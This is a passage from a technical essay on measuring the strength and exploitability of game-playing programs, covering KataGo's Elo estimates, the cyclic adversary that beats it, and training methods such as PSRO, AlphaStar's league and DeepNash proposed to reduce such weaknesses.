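KataGo's own rating also comes from games against fixed opponents. The 2022 network had no record against top professionals, so Wang and colleagues connected it to human ratings through other programs:

| Step | Change | Resulting rating |
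|---|---|---|
| Best human player at the time | | 3,845 |
| Early ELF OpenGo network with 80,000 rollouts, assumed to beat that player at least 90% of the time | +400 | 4,245 |
| ELF OpenGo's final network | +150 | 4,395 |
| KataGo's best 2019 network with 80,000 visits, assumed to be about equal | 0 | 4,395 |
| The same network with 1,600 visits | −834 | 3,561 |
| KataGo's 2022 network without search | −823 | 2,738 |
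| KataGo's 2022 network with 512 playouts | +1,762 | 4,500 |

Some links are weaker than others. The first relies on ELF OpenGo's 20 wins in 20 games against professionals. Wang and colleagues calculate that this record supports a win rate of at least 83% with 95% confidence, which would correspond to about 280 points instead of 400. The 834 points come from extending a trend line, not from games at 80,000 visits. The 823 points have better support because the 2022 network without search won 27 of 3,200 games against the 2019 network at 1,600 visits.

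The Elo gains from search were measured in games between KataGo networks, and they do not carry over to games against the adversary. Raising KataGo's search from 4,096 visits to ten million, a 2,400-fold increase, reduced the adversary's win rate from 97.3% to 72%, a gain of about 460 Elo points for KataGo. The chain above assigns 834 points to only a 50-fold increase. The many parallel search threads needed for ten million visits may have weakened KataGo somewhat, and returns from search may diminish. Even so, the Elo gain from search seems to depend heavily on the opponent.

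The chain is still good enough to show that KataGo is superhuman in ordinary play, because only an error of more than 600 points would change that conclusion at 512 playouts. Some independent evidence also supports the estimate without search. KataGo bots that used a slightly weaker network and no search ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th on the public server KGS, close to some of Europe's top 100 players. But server rankings are only a rough guide, since one player ranked 53rd on KGS was 10th in Europe, while another ranked 40th was 78th in Europe.

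The AlphaZero copy that Timbers and colleagues attacked shows how much the choice of anchor can matter. Wang and colleagues estimated its rating at 800 visits from its results relative to GNU Go and Pachi, another older program, whose approximate human grades they knew:

| Anchor | Anchor's approximate grade | AlphaZero's lead in Elo points | AlphaZero's estimated rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Go | 10 to 11 kyu | 2,099 | 3,174 |
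| Pachi, with 100,000 steps of search | At most 4 dan | 1,230 | 3,419 |
| Pachi, with 10,000 steps of search | 2 dan | 1,868 | 3,813 |

The highest and lowest rating estimates for the same program, with the same settings, differ by 639 points. The highest is just below the rating of the best human. If two programs' ratings differed by that much, the higher-rated one would win about 97.5% of their games, slightly more than the adversary wins against KataGo.

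This disagreement can arise without a loop. With a lead of 1,868 points over Pachi, the stronger program would lose only about one game in 47,000, far too few to measure by direct play, so the figure relies on intermediate opponents. The anchors' human grades are also approximate. Small errors and small departures from transitivity can add up over a chain this long, and we can't tell from the estimates alone which contributed more.

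### When a fixed opponent is still useful

The attack is surprising even though every Go program has some losing line and Czarnecki and colleagues had already proved that Go contains vast loops. Their proof doesn't explain the result, because its strategies win against opponents that are designed to resign, whereas KataGo was trained to win. Training the adversary also took at most 14% of KataGo's training compute and produced a general method that a person could learn and use, rather than a single losing line.

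The adversary trained against the same opponent it was then tested on, so its 97.3% win rate over 1,000 games is almost no evidence of how well it plays Go. This would make the comparison unfair as a test of skill, but Wang and colleagues use the win rate to measure KataGo's exploitability, which calls for an attacker trained against KataGo. For that purpose, the games are strong evidence about KataGo's worst case.

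Less direct optimisation can also distort the score. If a developer tests a hundred versions of a program against one anchor and keeps the highest scorer, that version is likely to be unusually well suited to beating that anchor, though the effect should be much smaller than after months of training against it.

The best argument for fixed opponents is that most programs never train to beat them. When a program hasn't, the cyclic part may be small, and a change in win rate may mostly reflect a change in strength. For example, the ratings of the 2022 network and the last victim from Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds closely predict how often each beats the other. That victim had learned to resist trained adversaries rather than to exploit the 2022 network.

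A program's win rate against a fixed opponent can overstate its strength even if it never trained against that opponent. The cyclic adversary never trained against Leela Zero, yet its 6.1% win rate would give it the rating of a strong professional, even if Leela Zero were only as strong as the best human. That rating is too high because Leela Zero also misjudges ring-shaped groups.

A good anchor must therefore also lack the weakness that the program has learned to exploit. This is hard to guarantee in Go, since ELF OpenGo and the transformer also lost some games to the original adversary, although it was not trained against them. Using several superhuman programs as anchors would have lowered the adversary's rating considerably but still made it look like a strong player, although two games against a novice showed that it was not.

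## Alternatives to a single fixed opponent

### A panel with some opponents withheld

Adding opponents to a test helps only if they have different weaknesses. A good panel would therefore include programs of different designs, older programs such as GNU Go, and human players of various ranks.

Some opponents in the panel should also be kept out of training, to show how much of a program's success carries over to new opponents. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, against separate agents that they had trained to follow particular human strategies and kept out of AlphaStar's training. AlphaStar's results against these agents improved as its training went on.

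### A check for loops

Researchers can check for a loop by having the challenger play a third player who loses to the reference opponent. If the third player wins, the challenger's score against the reference does not reflect general strength.

A few games are enough to detect a strong loop. Suppose KataGo beats a novice 99.9% of the time, which probably understates its advantage. The adversary beats KataGo 97.3% of the time, so if log-odds added up, the novice should beat the adversary about once in 36,000 games. The novice won both games they played. A mild loop is much harder to detect. If the ratings predict an even match but one player wins 60% of the time, it takes around 200 games to show this reliably.

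Whether the results form a loop depends on the third player. KataGo's checkpoint 127 is weaker than the 2022 network, but the cyclic attack works against it too. If researchers had used checkpoint 127 instead of a novice, the adversary would have beaten both other players and looked like the strongest of the three.

### A newly trained best response

A panel of opponents and a loop check both test the challenger. Testing how exploitable the reference is requires training a new adversary against it, as Timbers and colleagues do with their approximate best responses.

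Testing a program against opponents withheld from its training is a poor substitute for training a new adversary against it. The final victim of the nine-round experiment nearly always beat the continuous adversary, which it had never faced, but at 512 visits it usually lost to the atari adversary, which was trained specifically against it.

A report of such an attack should give the total compute, including what the adversary inherited from earlier training, and the amount of search each side used. It should also include failed attempts, because luck can affect the result of a single attack. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained five victims from different random starting points and attacked each one three times. In one of their games, some self-play victims were easy to beat and others were not. The Go attacks take too much compute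 to repeat like this, so we don't know how much the compute they need would vary.

### A report on the cyclic adversary

The table applies all three tests to the original cyclic adversary.

| Test | Opponent | Adversary's result |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | KataGo's 2022 network, 4,096 visits | Won 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| Withheld panel | Leela Zero | Won 6.1% of 132 games |
| Withheld panel | ELF OpenGo | Won 3.5% of 142 games |
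| Withheld panel | People on the server KGS | Ranked at about 17 kyu |
| Loop check | A novice who would lose to KataGo | Lost both games |
| Best response to the adversary | The 2022 network after 61 more GPU-days of training | Lost more than 95% of games at 256 visits |

The adversary is the newly trained response to KataGo. Training it took 2,223 GPU-days, which is 10% to 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Its results show that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.473.

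The other rows show that the adversary is not a strong player. The Elo formula puts it 623 points above KataGo but 475 points below Leela Zero. On a single scale, Leela Zero would then have to be almost 1,100 points stronger than KataGo, but KataGo had already overtaken Leela Zero in 2019.

The network in the last row comes from the first round of the nine-round experiment. Tseng and colleagues trained it as a defence, but it also serves as an approximate best response to the adversary. Its training started from an already very strong network, so its 61 GPU-days are not comparable with the compute used to train the adversary from random weights.

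### Searching for weak positions

Another way to look for weaknesses is to search for positions that a program handles badly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes one such method, MADRID, and applies it to TiZero, an agent trained to play simulated football.

MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells by the ball's location and stores starting positions for each cell. It repeatedly picks a stored position, changes it slightly and estimates TiZero's *regret*, which is how much better another policy would have done from there. The new position replaces the one already in its cell if its regret is higher. This maps weaknesses across the whole pitch rather than finding a single worst case. One of Samvelyan's examples involves the offside rule.

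A similar search in Go could sort positions by the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. This would automate some of the work David Wu and online players did by hand when they collected ring positions for KataGo's training. But it would not show that an opponent could reach those positions from an empty board. Nobody appears to have tried this method on a strong Go program.

### Requiring a new network to beat the current best

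The remaining methods change how a program trains. The simplest requires a new network to beat the current best one before replacing it. In AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, a new network needed to win 55% of its games against that network. AlphaZero dropped the test, while early KataGo required at least 100 wins in 200 games.

This rule protects against large drops in strength but doesn't reliably detect small differences. A network as strong as the current one passes KataGo's test about 53% of the time, and one that wins only 45% of games against the current network still passes about 9% of the time.

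The rule does not prevent loops, because it compares each network only with the one it would replace. In rock-paper-scissors, paper could replace rock, scissors could replace paper, and rock could then replace scissors, each winning every game. The cyclic adversary would also easily pass the test against KataGo. Nobody appears to have trained two Go programs that differ only in this rule and then attacked both.

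### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method that keeps earlier policies as opponents. They call it *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO. Each player starts with one policy that moves at random, and the method then repeats four steps:

1. Play the stored policies against each other and record the average results in a table.
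2. Use the table to choose a *meta-strategy* for each player, which gives the probability of using each stored policy.
3. Train a new policy, the *oracle*, against opponents drawn from the other player's meta-strategy.
4. Add the oracle to the stored policies.

PSRO can use different rules for choosing the meta-strategy. If the rule always picks the latest policy, PSRO becomes *iterated best response*, in which each player learns only to beat the opponent's newest version. If the rule gives every stored policy the same probability, PSRO becomes fictitious play. If the rule uses a Nash equilibrium of the table, PSRO becomes an older algorithm called *double oracle*.

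Double oracle avoids the endless loop in rock-paper-scissors. In this example, both players start with rock:

| Round | Stored strategies | Equilibrium among them | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing does better |

Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game if it computes exact best responses, but it may have to store every possible strategy first. Go has far too many strategies for this, and the best responses would also be only approximate.

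An equilibrium can also leave out strategies that would provide useful practice. Lanctot and colleagues point out that responses to an equilibrium may not work in parts of the game that the equilibrium never reaches, so they give every stored policy at least a small probability. This doesn't help if none of the stored policies reaches those positions. In Go, the method would depend on some oracle discovering rings, as the cyclic adversary did.

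Training a new oracle in every round is slow, so Lanctot and colleagues also developed a version that trains a fixed number of oracles in parallel, each using slightly outdated copies of the others. They tested their methods on small grid-world games and poker.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO might find the cyclic attack automatically and train the program to resist it, but they did not test this. Their nine rounds of training were closer to iterated best response, except that the victims' training data still included games against earlier adversaries. Research on PSRO continues, for example in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) and *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026). But nobody appears to have used PSRO to train a Go program as strong as KataGo and then attacked it.

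### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar also trained against a large collection of earlier players, called a *league*. StarCraft II has three races, each with its own units, and players must scout to learn what their opponent is doing. Vinyals and colleagues expected many loops among its strategies. Their league had three types of agent:

- *Main agents* learn to beat everyone in the league. There was one for each race.
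- *Main exploiters* look for weaknesses in the current main agents.
- *League exploiters* look for strategies that beat the whole league.

All three types regularly add frozen copies of themselves to the league. Over 44 days of training, it grew to almost 900 players.

A main agent spends 35% of its games on self-play and 50% on opponents drawn from the whole league. The other 15% go to past main exploiters and to earlier main agents it can no longer beat. Playing every past opponent equally often would waste games on those it already beats, so the league gives more games to the difficult ones. The probability of choosing opponent $B$ for agent $A$ is proportional to

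$$\big(1-P(A\text{ beats }B)\big)^p,$$

where a larger $p$ concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. For example, suppose $p=2$ and an agent beats three past players in 99%, 70% and 40% of games. It then plays the last of them 80% of the time, the second 20%, and the first almost never.

The exploiters resemble the Go adversaries. A main exploiter starts from a network trained on human games. If it wins less than 20% of its games against the current main agents, it spends some of its time playing their earlier versions, which are easier to learn against. Once it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, a frozen copy joins the league and the exploiter starts again from the human-trained network. Vinyals and colleagues reset the exploiters to keep their strategies varied, whereas each adversary in the nine-round Go experiment started from the previous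 one.

To see what the exploiters contributed, Vinyals and colleagues trained smaller leagues on one map with one race:

| Agents in the league | Main agent's rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

*Relative population performance* compares two whole leagues when each plays its best mixture of players against the other. Adding exploiters improved both measures considerably, but it also meant training more agents.

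A second comparison, using main agents alone, varied how they chose their opponents:

| Training opponents | Main agent's rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current agents (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Mostly difficult past players | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half difficult past players | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents trained by self-play are rated almost as highly as those trained with the mixture in the last row, but they are much more likely to forget how to beat earlier versions of themselves. The ratings come from games against a set of fixed test agents, so this is another case where such ratings don't reveal a weakness.

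AlphaStar's final agents were rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. They played on anonymous accounts, so opponents generally didn't know they were facing AlphaStar and couldn't study it from game to game. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be if people played it repeatedly.

The main exploiters' results got worse over time, which suggests that the main agents became harder to exploit. But the exploiters had limited time in each attempt, so a stronger test would be to freeze the finished agents and train a new adversary against them for much longer.

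*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* builds on this work. Its abstract reports that training exploiters towards specified goals makes them much better at finding weaknesses. It also describes agents that model their opponent during a game.

Nobody appears to have attacked a strong Go program trained in such a league. AlphaStar also relied on human games, and without them its rating in the smaller experiments fell from 1,540 to 149. Human games would probably help less with rings, which are rare in human Go too.

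### Training against a population

Czempin and Gleave tested a simpler method and, unlike Vinyals and colleagues, evaluated it against newly trained adversaries. They trained one agent, the protagonist, against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. Training alternated between the opponents, which learned to beat a fixed protagonist, and the protagonist, which learned to beat all of them.

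The experiments used two small games. In one, Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a light beam. Self-play agents trained for 25 million steps, and an adversary needed fewer than 15 million on average to do better than its victim. The adversary needed nearly twice as many steps against an agent trained with 80 opponents as against a self-play agent.

With a population of 80 opponents, this protection took 81 times as much training as a single agent, because each opponent trained for as many steps as the protagonist. It was also temporary. Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the protagonists on average, whereas adversaries' average results against self-play agents got worse after a while. Czempin and Gleave suggest that training against self-play agents may simply be less stable.

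In the other game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other must work it out from the first player's movements. The attack worked only after the researchers let the players send each other messages that had no effect on the rules or the score. An ideal player would ignore these messages, but the adversary could use them to confuse its victim. Training against two opponents was enough to make the protagonist much more robust, and larger populations brought no clear further benefit.

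Czempin and Gleave suspect that the number of opponents needed depends more on how many broad strategies a game has than on how many positions it has. If so, Go might need fewer opponents than its size suggests. But networks in the nine-round experiment that resisted one kind of ring still lost to others, which gives reason for doubt. Using 80 opponents would also multiply KataGo's already large training compute by 81. Nobody appears to have tried the method on a strong Go program.

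### DeepNash

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat et al., 2022) describes DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, in which players cannot see the identity of their opponent's pieces. DeepNash learns through a form of self-play designed to approach a Nash equilibrium without storing a league of opponents.

Simple learning rules can circle around an equilibrium forever. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses rock too often drives the opponent towards paper, which then makes scissors attractive, and so on. DeepNash changes the rewards to penalize each player for moving away from a reference policy. This damps the circling until learning settles on a policy, which becomes the new reference. As the process repeats, the reference policy should move towards an equilibrium of the original game.

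DeepNash reached the level of human experts at Stratego without tree search. Perolat and colleagues tested it against eight existing Stratego programs and against experts on the online platform Gravon. These results show that it is strong, but none of those opponents was trained against a frozen copy of it.

Wang and colleagues mention the method as a possible defence for Go and note that Stratego's game tree is $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's, so the size of Go alone doesn't rule the method out. But a Go version without search would lose much of KataGo's strength, and combining the method with search would require further work. Tseng and colleagues also recommend trying the method, but nobody appears to have tested it on Go against a trained adversary.

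### Language models trained on games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) directly compared self-play with training against fixed opponents. They trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker and a simple negotiation game to see whether playing games would improve the models' reasoning on other tasks, such as mathematics.

One model trained against a fixed copy of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, while another played itself:

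| Training step | Win rate against fixed Gemini | Self-play win rate against its version 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Liu and colleagues interpret the win rates in the first column as evidence that the model learned to exploit Gemini rather than to reason better, but general improvement could also explain them. Their better evidence is that self-play improved results on other tasks more than training against fixed opponents did. Training against an opponent that moved at random did not help.

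Part of the self-play evaluation also required a fixed opponent, so the models were tested against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was not used in training. A model trained on all three games had an average win rate of 59.5% across those games and three new ones, compared with 18.7% before training. Using a withheld opponent was sensible, but the comparison measures performance and reasoning, not how easily a new adversary could beat the models.

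### Opponents that keep learning

All the methods so far produce a program that can still be frozen and attacked. Tseng and colleagues also suggest updating the victim while an adversary is trying to learn an exploit. For example, a Go server could retrain its program on recent losses, or watch for an account that keeps steering games towards similar positions.

The nine-round experiment suggests that such updates could help, since learning to resist a known attack took little compute. But the learning still took time, and an attacker could win many games in the meantime. The continuous adversary succeeded even though its victim changed to newer official networks during the attack. This was only a weak test of an updating defence, because KataGo's developers were not yet training it on that adversary's games.

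Updating the victim also makes scores harder to compare over time. Suppose a challenger $x$ plays a victim $K$, and a later version $y$ plays the updated victim $K'$. In the notation of the previous section, the difference between their results is

$$\phi(y,K')-\phi(x,K)=\big[f(y)-f(x)\big]-\big[f(K')-f(K)\big]+\big[c(y,K')-c(x,K)\big].$$

A frozen victim's strength does not change, so any change in the challenger's win rate, apart from sampling noise, comes from the challenger. If the victim is also being updated, the win rate depends on both programs' progress, even in a perfectly transitive game. If the challenger wins 60% of games in both March and June, both programs may have stayed the same, or both may have improved by 200 rating points.

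The order of the games matters too. An attack that wins its first 500 games and loses the next 500 has the same 50% score as one that is evenly matched throughout, although the victims' defences are very different. Researchers would need to report how the win rate changed and how many games the victim lost before it adapted. They could also save frozen copies of the victim at regular intervals and test each challenger against all of them. This would make the scores comparable again but would not measure the effect of the updates.

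An attacker who has downloaded the program can also keep a frozen copy, train against it for as long as they like, and then use the attack against the updated public version. To stop this, an update would have to defeat an attack its developers had not seen, and none of the defences tested on KataGo has done that reliably.
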